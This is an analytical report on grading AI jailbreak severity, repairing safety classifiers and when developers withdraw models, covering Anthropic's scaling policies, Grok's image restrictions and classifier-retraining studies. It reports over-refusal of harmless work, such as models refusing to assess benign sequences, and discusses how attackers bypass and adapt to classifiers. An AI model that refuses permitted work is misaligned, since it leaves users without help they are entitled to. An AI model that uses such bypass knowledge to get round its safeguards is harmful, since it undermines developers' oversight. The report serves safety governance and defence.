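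The grade is also somewhat at odds with the purpose of the classifiers. Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk use, which it expects to block in Fable 5 even though professionals do such work every day. The demonstration in Amazon's report arguably falls in that category, but it could still be graded CJS-0 because the scale measures what an attacker gains, regardless of whether the developer meant to block the output. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but admits that it knows few of the specifics.

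### When the baseline moves

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, calls the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that the choice is especially hard in cybersecurity because vulnerabilities keep appearing and disappearing, and because today's advanced capabilities may become ordinary defensive practice.

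The moving baseline works well in the Log4Shell example. The grade falls because defenders know about the vulnerability and can find it with ordinary scanners, so the jailbreak is less dangerous. But the capability gain can also fall because rival models become able to find vulnerabilities that nobody has yet discovered or repaired. The scale lowers the grade in this case too, even though attackers have more ways to find those vulnerabilities. Anthropic answers that defenders also benefit from wide access, and that if many models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. That is plausible where defenders act quickly, but less so for old equipment that nobody updates.

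Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and both models can find vulnerabilities that no earlier tool could. Someone then discovers a jailbreak for each. A grader assessing either jailbreak may count the other company's model among the tools attackers already have, which makes the capability gain zero. Both jailbreaks would then be graded CJS-0, even though attackers had no way to find these vulnerabilities a week earlier.

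A rival's weak safeguards can have a similar effect. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found none for Fable 5 after spending more than $14,200. If a grader measures severity against what an attacker could already get from a rival model for $58, poor safeguards at xAI lower the severity grade of a jailbreak at Anthropic. The effect is limited because cheap access to a weaker model does not replace access to a stronger one. There is a reason to grade this way, since FAR.AI warns that an attacker refused by one model can try the next. Comparing a jailbreak with the tools currently available is sensible for deciding which one to fix first. But if the same comparison is used to decide whether a model may be released, the original danger can disappear from the record even though no one has reduced it. A developer could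 address this by publishing two grades, one against today's tools and one against those available when it released the model.

Anthropic also uses the moving baseline to decide what to block. It wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. As those models improve, the classifiers need to block less, and fewer failures count as serious.

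### Who does the grading

A developer that grades a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in a low score. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own system for scoring vulnerabilities, and argues that a scale owned by the companies it assesses will have trouble gaining trust. It would prefer that an independent body own the scale, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The newsletter's author acknowledges that he helped found OWASP's competing effort. The rule against lowering a level gives some protection, but it applies only after the developer has chosen the four scores. A developer that wanted a low grade could score capability gain as zero.

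Outsiders also have difficulty checking that score. Measuring how much a jailbreak unblocks would ideally involve comparing the jailbroken model with an unrestricted one, which only Anthropic and its vetted partners have. Even ordinary testing of Fable 5 is difficult. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions as 93.18%, or 55.56% if refusals count as failures. It concludes that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure the model's capabilities directly. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and found them extraordinarily strong, but that judgement covers the safeguards as a whole and does not grade the Amazon finding.

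The CNAS proposal would move the grading to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from other companies and assess its severity. This would reduce the conflict of interest, although officials might have their own reasons to prefer a high or low grade.

### Competing scales

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework is the closest thing to a revision of the CJS scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on it before then. The framework has almost the same four axes as the CJS scale, each scored from zero to three, and a moving baseline. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in the newer one.

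One of the Forum's changes bears directly on the Amazon example. Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores, so a jailbreak with a small gain shouldn't get a high rating just because it is public and easy to use. This would soften the jump between zero and one in Anthropic's draft. The Forum also defines a capability score of three to mean that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards, so the score depends partly on the model itself as well as on the competition. It stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero isn't necessarily harmless, but that ordinary policies and security practice should deal with it.

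In June, a few days before Anthropic's detailed draft, CNAS published its own four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in the CJS scale, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Resilient Cyber finds a related gap in Anthropic's proposal, which leaves out what the jailbroken model has access to. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot.

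0DIN's scale runs from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, it gives higher scores to jailbreaks that affect many models and vendors, work across many subjects and produce dangerous output. It doesn't lower the score for what attackers could already do with other tools. A jailbreak that works on every leading model therefore scores higher on 0DIN's scale, while on the CJS scale the same fact may count as evidence that attackers gain nothing from any one of them.

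OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it, covers a wider range of problems, including corrupted training data and AI agents that act against their instructions. This breadth makes it less precise about jailbreaks, but it may suit companies that have to rank a jailbreak against other problems in an AI system.

### What a grade triggers

Anthropic says it will use the scale to calibrate its response to new jailbreaks, but it has made a specific promise only for the most severe class. It will begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately after confirming that a jailbreak is that severe. It has not committed to withdrawing a model at any level, including CJS-4.

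Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. But none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak, so one that is an emergency because someone is using it could score the same as one that nobody is using. The grader would have to use the discretion in the fourth step to tell them apart.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a precedent, rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 and long determined how quickly US federal agencies had to fix them. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those mandates with a decision procedure called SSVC, after years of complaints that CVSS scores ignored whether attackers were exploiting a vulnerability or could reach it. The newsletter also cites research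 that found that choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

CNAS goes further than Anthropic in naming possible responses. It lists patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with a verified identity, and cutting off public access. It says that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, but doesn't specify which combination of scores should lead to which response. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum's framework is meant to help developers identify which vulnerabilities need attention. A developer could follow it faithfully to set priorities without considering whether the model should stay online.

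All of these scales also grade one jailbreak at a time. On the tolerant reading, a permission depends on how often jailbreaks appear and how long they keep working, and a single grade includes neither. Ten medium-severity jailbreaks in a month might be a better reason to doubt the safeguards than one high-severity jailbreak, but Anthropic's draft takes other jailbreaks into account only when they combine into something worse. To decide whether the permission still holds, a developer would need to record when each jailbreak appeared, how severe it was and how long it took to fix.

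## Responses from patching to full shutdown

A developer that has confirmed a bypass can do many things short of taking the model offline. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort the options into five kinds. They assume the developer still controls access to the model, so their scheme doesn't cover open-weight models.

| Kind of correction | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
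| User-based restriction | Who can use the model | OpenAI blocked access from Italy |
| Access frequency limit | How often people can use it | Hypothetical: a developer caps prompts per hour after people use automated agents for cyberattacks |
| Capability or feature restriction | What the model can do | X stopped the chatbot Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing |
| Use case restriction | What people can use it for | Anthropic blocks professional drug development on Fable 5 |
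| Shutdown | Whether anyone can use it | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its language model Galactica after three days |

The Fable 5 restriction was in place at launch, so it is a safeguard rather than a correction, but a developer could impose the same limit later. A shutdown can also be temporary, as with Fable 5, which returned after Anthropic repaired its safeguards.

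Which restriction helps depends on how the harm comes about. A cap on prompts per hour slows a propaganda campaign, which needs a great deal of text, but barely affects someone who needs a few dozen answers about a weapon over several weeks. Blocking individual users works if few people are misusing the model and the developer can identify them. If the developer can't identify them, it can admit only approved users. A developer that already keeps a list of approved users can shut out everyone else in a crisis and continue to serve customers such as emergency services.

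### The limits on Grok in January 2026

A correction can miss most of the problem, as happened with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. People were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. *After 'digital undressing' criticism, Elon Musk's Grok limits some image generation* (Gold, 2026) reports that the limit applied only when someone tagged Grok in a public post. Anyone could still use the "edit image" button on X, and Grok's website and app still generated images for free. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

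About six days later, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. In *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*, Thubron (2026) notes that journalists at The Verge could still produce them easily in the UK with free accounts. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. Some of that content could be old, so the finding doesn't prove that the January block was still failing.

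The first restriction changed who could use one route to the feature but did not change the feature itself. The delay before the second restriction also allowed more harm. One estimate, cited by Thubron, put the output at 6,700 such images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have produced nearly a million more in the six days between the two restrictions. Each of these images harms someone as soon as it circulates, so X did not have the time to respond that a developer might have with a slow weapons project.

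### Four stages of a response

O'Brien and colleagues borrow their process from cybersecurity and divide it into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

To prepare, the developer works out which threats it might face, sets triggers for action and decides who may act on them. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model misbehaves overnight while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts it down without asking anyone, because the written plan allows it. The developer also agrees on fallbacks with customers who can't safely lose the service. Contracts that guarantee minimum uptime need exceptions for emergencies, or the developer will be under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

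When monitoring raises an alert, staff must work out whether it is a real incident, a false alarm or a harmless event such as an authorised security test. If the triggers are too sensitive, staff may stop taking alerts seriously, and automatic triggers may take the model down for no reason.

Execution begins once staff have confirmed an incident. They alert the authorities and other companies where necessary, judge the severity, and then try to contain the damage and remove its cause. Disabling the account of someone who is designing a pathogen contains the damage, provided that they haven't already shared the design, but doesn't remove the cause. The model will still help the next person who asks in the same way until the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

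Recovery covers deciding whether to restore service. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe, including tests that ideally involve outsiders. The developer should also find out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

This plan is theoretical, and few real incidents were available to inform it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists deployment corrections among the problems that still need technical work.

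### How the technical repairs work

Banning an account is usually the quickest step. Monitoring flags a conversation, an analyst checks it, and the developer disables the account and perhaps blocks the IP address behind it. The bypass still works for everyone else, and the banned user may return under another name. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who they are and what they want, but this is harder to justify if every further answer brings someone closer to a weapon.

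To widen the safety margin, engineers lower the score at which the existing classifier blocks a request. Before deploying the new threshold, they check how many more harmless requests it would block in a sample of ordinary traffic. This requires no training, but it works only if the classifier already gives the bypass requests a somewhat elevated score. If the classifier blocks at 0.5 and the attacker's requests score 0.4, lowering the threshold to 0.3 will catch them. If the requests score 0.01, a threshold low enough to catch them would block almost everything.

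A developer can reduce the effect of its safeguards on harmless users by sending flagged requests to a weaker model. When the biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less useful to an attacker. A student with an innocent question still gets an answer, so the developer can set the classifier to flag more requests than it could if it refused them outright. Rerouting doesn't protect against requests the classifier misses, because those still go to the stronger model.

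Retraining is the only one of these measures that teaches the classifier to recognise the bypass. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect examples of the bypass that worked.
2. Have a language model write many variants of them, along with harmless requests that look similar.
3. Train the classifier on the new examples together with older material.
4. Test it on fresh variants, on earlier attacks and on harmless requests.
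5. Deploy it if it passes, and otherwise go back to step 2.

### Repair from a few examples

In 2024 it was unclear how many examples the first step needed. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested five repair methods, giving each a single successful example of six types of attack. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants of each example. The best method, retraining the classifier that screens incoming requests, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6% and that of altered versions by 93.6%, averaged over three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without the variants, attacks on the retrained system still succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all of them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

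The models in that study are now old, but Anthropic's 2025 experiment with prompts from its public contest found a comparable drop of about 95%. More seriously, the researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design around it. They also assume that the developer can recognise successful attacks afterwards, which may be harder than the repair.

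Later researchers have also tried to automate the recognition of new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for requests unlike its training data and updates itself on them. It reached its best performance against new attacks after a median of two updates, although some attacks took as many as 38. The method can miss attacks that don't look unusual. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried it on six threats they had found in live traffic. The detector never reacted to two of them, which used ordinary language about harmful topics the classifier hadn't covered, so the classifier never learned to block them.

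Ming and colleagues built a system for the Chinese security company Sangfor, which has used it since April 2026 to update a commercial classifier. Staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. The system then spends roughly five hours generating 4,000 training examples, three checking them and six training the classifier. The whole repair takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a second round of training, down from the 40 to 90 hours Sangfor's staff used to need.

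The system tests every new version of its classifier before release using the F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses attacks or blocks harmless requests. The new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. The system also trains each version from the same starting model on all the examples it has kept. This preserves earlier repairs and makes it easy to discard a bad update.

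In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to Sangfor's staff.

These are the company's own results, since two of the researchers work there. The threats tested included gambling and misinformation, but not weapons. The system handles only single requests or exchanges, but a weapons project may span many conversations. The repair time starts when someone supplies the examples, so it excludes the time the bypass went unnoticed. Ming and colleagues could also have automated the confirmation, but they kept people involved partly because an attacker might otherwise feed the system misleading examples and corrupt the classifier.

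### What repairs cost harmless users

A repair can catch more attacks without blocking more harmless requests. Sangfor's original classifier blocked about 67% of the harmless requests in one of the six tests because it treated an unusual style of request as a sign of harm. After the update, it blocked 1.7% of them and caught slightly more of the attacks. The training material included harmless requests in the same style, so the classifier could learn that the style alone wasn't a sign of harm. But retraining can also make a classifier block more harmless requests, as it did with difficult biology questions in Anthropic's 2025 experiment.

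Widening a classifier's safety margin blocks more harmless requests, as happened with Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because it judged that the model could give a malicious user significant help and it didn't yet have a precise classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published about two months after the launch, announced a classifier that blocked less. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses and asking experts to comment. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. In its tests, biology requests were sent to a weaker model about 85% less often.

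If people asked the same questions before and after the change, it let Fable 5 answer about 85 of every 100 requests that the old classifier would have diverted, including questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. The other 15 weren't necessarily dangerous either, since Fable 5 still diverts legitimate research in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic defends the wide margin by saying that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence for a temporary measure. Anthropic says the narrower classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests but doesn't say how many it misses, so it is hard to tell whether the change made the model easier to misuse.

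*BioFirewall* (2026) gives an outside count of a similar problem. It tested language models on screening biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, respectively. Either a classifier or the models' own refusal training could have caused the refusals, and in both cases precautions against biological misuse interfered with a biological safety check.

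Even a small change in the refusal rate affects many people if the service is large. Suppose a developer handles ten million requests a day (an invented number). At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for their production classifier, the developer would block 5,000 of them. If an emergency repair raised the rate back to the 0.38% of the 2025 system, the developer would block 38,000. Most of the extra 33,000 would probably be harmless, because very few users are trying to build weapons. Blocking them would be a real loss to users, but a small one compared with a full shutdown, which would block all ten million.

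### Weighing a repair against withdrawal

Withdrawal is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. A simple estimate of the harm it prevents each day is

B = n · p · H · (1 − s)

where *n* is the number of successful misuses per day, *p* is the chance that one of them leads to serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm in dollars, and *s* is the share of attackers who could do the same with another tool. The last factor matters because withdrawing a model doesn't stop someone who can simply switch to another.

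All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a narrow bypass allows two successful misuses a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and 80% of the attackers have an alternative. Withdrawal then prevents 2 × 0.00001 × $10 billion × 0.2 = $40,000 of expected harm a day. Now suppose a universal bypass allows 50 successful misuses a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same harm, and only 10% of the attackers have an alternative. Withdrawal then prevents 50 × 0.0001 × $10 billion × 0.9 = $45 million of expected harm a day.

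If withdrawal costs users and the developer a combined $1 million a day, it saves 1/25 of its cost in the narrow case and 45 times its cost in the universal case. These results depend heavily on *p*, so the following table varies *p* and keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Chance of harm per misuse | Harm prevented per day, narrow bypass | Harm prevented per day, universal bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $4,000 | $450,000 |
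| 1 in 100,000 | $40,000 | $4.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $400,000 | $45 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4 million | $450 million |

Withdrawal isn't worthwhile for either bypass in the top row, but it is for both in the bottom row. It breaks even at a chance of about 1 in 450,000 for the universal bypass and 1 in 4,000 for the narrow one. The kind of bypass affects the decision only when the chance is between those two values.

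Nobody can measure *p* well enough to say which row is right. Suppose the universal bypass stays open for 30 days, people misuse the model 1,500 times, and nothing terrible happens. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the contests, the developer can be 95% confident only that *p* is below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. That limit is about 900 times the break-even value, so a quiet month is almost no evidence that leaving the model online was right. The developer can estimate *n* roughly from logs and use comparisons with other models to help estimate *s*, but *p* and *H* depend on expert judgement about events that have rarely or never happened. The developer would also bear much of the loss from withdrawal, while most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people, so it has a motive to choose a low *p*.

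The example has so far compared withdrawal with doing nothing, but developers usually have other options. Suppose the developer can also deploy a quick repair that costs $100,000 a day because it blocks some harmless requests. Withdrawal would cost $900,000 a day more than the repair. For the universal bypass, withdrawal is worth the extra cost unless the repair stops at least 98% of the misuse.

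The two results that Peng and colleagues reported fall on either side of this line. A repair that stops 99.6% of misuse leaves $180,000 a day in expected harm, so the developer should keep the model online. One that stops 93.6% leaves about $2.9 million, so it should withdraw the model. The same repair could therefore be good enough if attackers repeat what they did before, and inadequate if they adapt. (This treats a fall in the success rate as an equal fall in misuse, which is generous to the repair, because attackers can try again.)

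A developer could also withdraw the model only until it has tested a repair. If that takes a day, as it usually did at Sangfor, the withdrawal costs $1 million and prevents $45 million of expected harm. The formula probably exaggerates the value of acting on the first day if the harm comes from a weapons project that needs many answers over several weeks, because one day's answers don't achieve much and a repair on the second day would still interrupt the project. In that case, *p* rises the longer the bypass stays open rather than staying fixed. The first day matters as much as any other when harm follows quickly from one or two answers.

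### When repair cannot keep up

Sometimes a bypass can't be repaired quickly. Sangfor's system failed twice on the attack in the poorly covered language, and a developer in that position may not know whether the next attempt will take a day or a month. In the meantime, the developer could block the whole language, which would be unfair to the people who speak it but far less disruptive than withdrawal. The case for withdrawal is strongest when no such stopgap exists, for example because the bypass works in every language and on every topic, and the classifier can't tell it from ordinary use.

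Even when each repair works, new threats can also arrive faster than staff can fix them. Before Sangfor automated the work, its staff could deal with three or four new threats a month. At that rate, seven to nine of the 15 threats from those two months would still have been open at the end, and the backlog would have kept growing. Staff may not have noticed some of the 15 without the new system, but attackers can exploit weaknesses that a company hasn't noticed.

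O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and people use it to develop attacks on a second company's more capable model. The second company's filters catch some of the attacks, but it can't fix the vulnerabilities fast enough, and its model starts giving out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping approved customers online, but attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it removes all access. It restores the service only after training its defences against the leaked model and testing them.

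The repair method that Peng and colleagues tested needs at least one successful attack to learn from, so even a fast repair may come too late if a single answer can do great harm.

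## What developers' safety policies say about withdrawing a model

If a repair comes too late or doesn't work, someone has to decide whether the model stays online. A developer can partly settle this in advance by stating in its safety policy which failures mean a model may no longer be deployed. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in writing to take a model offline in some circumstances, although it is unclear whether a jailbreak was one of them. It then removed the promise and had not restored it when Fable 5 went offline in June.

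### What Anthropic had to show before a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. It required models above the weapons threshold to have safeguards that met seven criteria. One was attack testing, for which Anthropic relied on its public contest. Two others, rapid remediation and monitoring, concerned the period after launch.

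To meet the rapid remediation requirement, Anthropic had to show that it would find and repair any compromise, including a jailbreak, "promptly enough to prevent the overall system from meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability" to cause a catastrophe. The requirement set no deadline in days, because the time available depends on the threat. The invented attacker from earlier needs 100 answers and can get ten a day once a universal jailbreak is public. A repair after three days would leave him with 30 answers. Ten days would be too late to stop him, but a repair then might still stop someone whose project takes months.

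For monitoring, Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and how often it would review that evidence. Its 2025 prediction about how often public universal jailbreaks would be available is evidence of this kind. This requirement comes close to a trigger for withdrawal, because defining the accepted range also defines when a system is outside it. But Anthropic did not have to say what it would do if the evidence showed that the system was outside that range.

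Anthropic declined to set a pass mark for the attack tests, explaining in a footnote that a principled one would depend partly on how good its monitoring was and how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks. Fast responses could therefore justify accepting a weaker test result. If responses turned out to be slower than promised, the same result might no longer be good enough.

Staff set out the case for the safeguards in a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the case was convincing. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. They also had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

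Directly after these steps, Anthropic added that if it could not show what was required, it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". This appears to have applied to the yearly re-approval as well as to the first decision. On that reading, it is the clearest link in version 2.2 between failed safeguards and a restriction, but a slow one, because a jailbreak discovered a week after approval might not be formally reviewed for almost a year. Anthropic's separate promise to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days partly addressed this delay.

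### The promise to "de-deploy"

Section 6.2 of version 2.2 applied whenever a model required the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic was "unable to implement them immediately". The company would then proceed as follows:

1. Adopt interim measures that give the same level of assurance but are faster or simpler. Anthropic's examples were blocking answers, sending requests on one subject to a weaker model, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed the service least for customers.
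2. If no interim measure could adequately reduce the risk, "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold.
3. Redeploy the model once it could meet the ASL-3 deployment standard.

Anthropic expected that it would rarely need such a withdrawal. It did not say whether the section covered safeguards that fail after launch or only models later found to need stronger safeguards, and there are good arguments for both readings.

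On the narrow reading, section 6.2 was for a model that turned out to be more dangerous than Anthropic had thought. The company retested existing models as well as new ones, partly because people keep finding ways to get more capability from the same model. If a retest showed that a deployed model was above the threshold, the stronger safeguards might not exist yet, which fits the word "implement". But after a jailbreak, the safeguards are already in place and someone has bypassed them.

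Anthropic dealt with jailbreaks separately in section 7.1, where it promised internal procedures for severe jailbreaks, "including restricting access in safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated". That promise would be partly redundant if section 6.2 already covered jailbreaks. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic had said it would respond to a new jailbreak by retraining and testing the classifiers. If it couldn't patch the jailbreak immediately, it would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the safety rules. It did not mention taking the model offline.

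On the broad reading, a company that can't repair a serious jailbreak has not implemented the required safeguards, however many classifiers it runs. In 2024 Anthropic had stopped defining those safeguards as a list of tools and begun defining them by the results they had to achieve, one of which was the prompt repair of jailbreaks. Anthropic also summarised the whole policy as a commitment not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels".

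The wording of section 6.2 favours the narrow reading, but the broad one fits the policy's purpose better, because requiring safeguards at launch achieves little if nothing has to change when they fail a week later. Where the wording was unclear, Anthropic's rule was to follow the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer and try to clarify the text in the next update. That update, version 3.0, removed the section.

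The two readings would often have led to the same response. Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak of the biology classifier, and the repair will take three weeks. On the broad reading, Anthropic could send every biology question to a weaker model in the meantime and keep the stronger one online for everything else. It would have to withdraw the stronger model only if the jailbreak also disguised biology questions as something else, so that the system couldn't tell which ones to divert. On the narrow reading, the company would follow its internal procedures, which might well lead to the same steps. The difference is that on the broad reading, Anthropic would have broken its own policy by keeping the stronger model online after the interim measures failed.

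Neither reading of section 6.2 would have covered the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, which unlocked only hacking. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. It listed cyber operations only as an ability that needed further investigation, with no threshold or required safeguards.

Even before the rewrite, Anthropic's policy said it might lower the safeguards it required for a release if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

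### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says that, on its own, it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably include showing that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". That caveat is realistic given the contest results. But unlike version 2.2, version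 3.0 does not impose restrictions on a model when the standard is not met.

Anthropic does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This limits how far the company can weaken its defences, but it doesn't directly limit the risk. Suppose attackers automate their work and can now break the old classifiers in one day and the new ones in two. Anthropic has kept its promise because the new classifiers are more robust than the old ones, even though anyone with the right tools can bypass them in two days.

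Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Once it has described a safeguard in a report, it must either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. A reader would hope that such a report would include deviations like the contractor traffic that ran without biological weapons classifiers until April 2026.

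Regular Risk Reports improve on a yearly re-approval because they are more frequent and public, but they are too slow to help during an incident. Anthropic publishes additional analyses between reports when it has a significantly more capable or more dangerous model, but it does not have to publish one when a safeguard fails. If a serious jailbreak appears the day after a report, the public may have to wait six months for Anthropic to disclose it, unless the company chooses to do so sooner or a law requires it.

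The basis for the decision has changed as well. In each report, Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. A simplified version of the two rules is:

Version 2.2: deploy only if R ≤ T

Version 3.0: deploy if, in the company's judgement, B > R

Here *R* and *T* are the risk and its accepted level, as before, and *B* is now the expected benefit. Suppose T is 1, B is 10, and a jailbreak raises R from 0.5 to 1.5 (all invented numbers). The model is now too risky to deploy under the old rule, but it would remain acceptable under the new one until R reached 10. The new rule therefore lets a more useful model stay deployed after a worse safeguard failure. Weighing benefits against risks is a reasonable way to make decisions, and the previous section used a similar approach to estimate whether withdrawal is worthwhile. But Anthropic earns the revenue and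 also estimates B and R, and it has published no number for either.

Version 3.0 also lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it considers a model a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. This promise partly solves the problem with moving baselines described earlier, because it keeps the original danger on the record, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on that danger.

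### Whether the promise came back

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has no clause on withdrawing a deployed model. It also lacks version 2.2's commitment to have procedures for severe jailbreaks, which Anthropic did not restore in any of its four revisions between April and July 2026. Anthropic may still have such procedures, but this policy no longer requires them.

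The closest remaining text is in an appendix about competitors, where Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic added this in version 3.1, in April, after readers asked for clearer wording. It said it had always been free to pause and was only making this clearer. That is surely right, but any company is free to stop selling its product, with or without a policy.

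The same appendix contains two firmer commitments to delay development and deployment. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment depends on whether anyone has bypassed the safeguards against weapons or hacking, and "delay" doesn't naturally describe withdrawing a model that people already use.

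Version 3.3 of Anthropic's safety policy was in force when Fable 5 was suspended. In that version, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, adjusted the rules on additional risk analyses and changed some terminology. Version 3.4 came a month after the suspension. Its five changes concern the threshold for automated research and the preparation, redaction and review of Risk Reports. None of them deals with jailbreaks, and version 3.4 has no capability threshold for cybersecurity, the field in which the Fable 5 jailbreak occurred.

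Anthropic may still have a plan for a cybersecurity jailbreak despite the missing threshold. It says it wants to keep this policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it handles some legal requirements in separate documents. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic promises immediate mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks. But it doesn't specify in either the policy or the scale when it would take a model offline.

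### The dispute over the rewrite

In explaining the change to version 3.0, Anthropic called the old policy a partial success, because the need to comply had pushed it to develop its classifiers and the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. But it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly didn't happen. It was too hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. A long laboratory trial on biological risk gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its attention towards competitiveness and growth.

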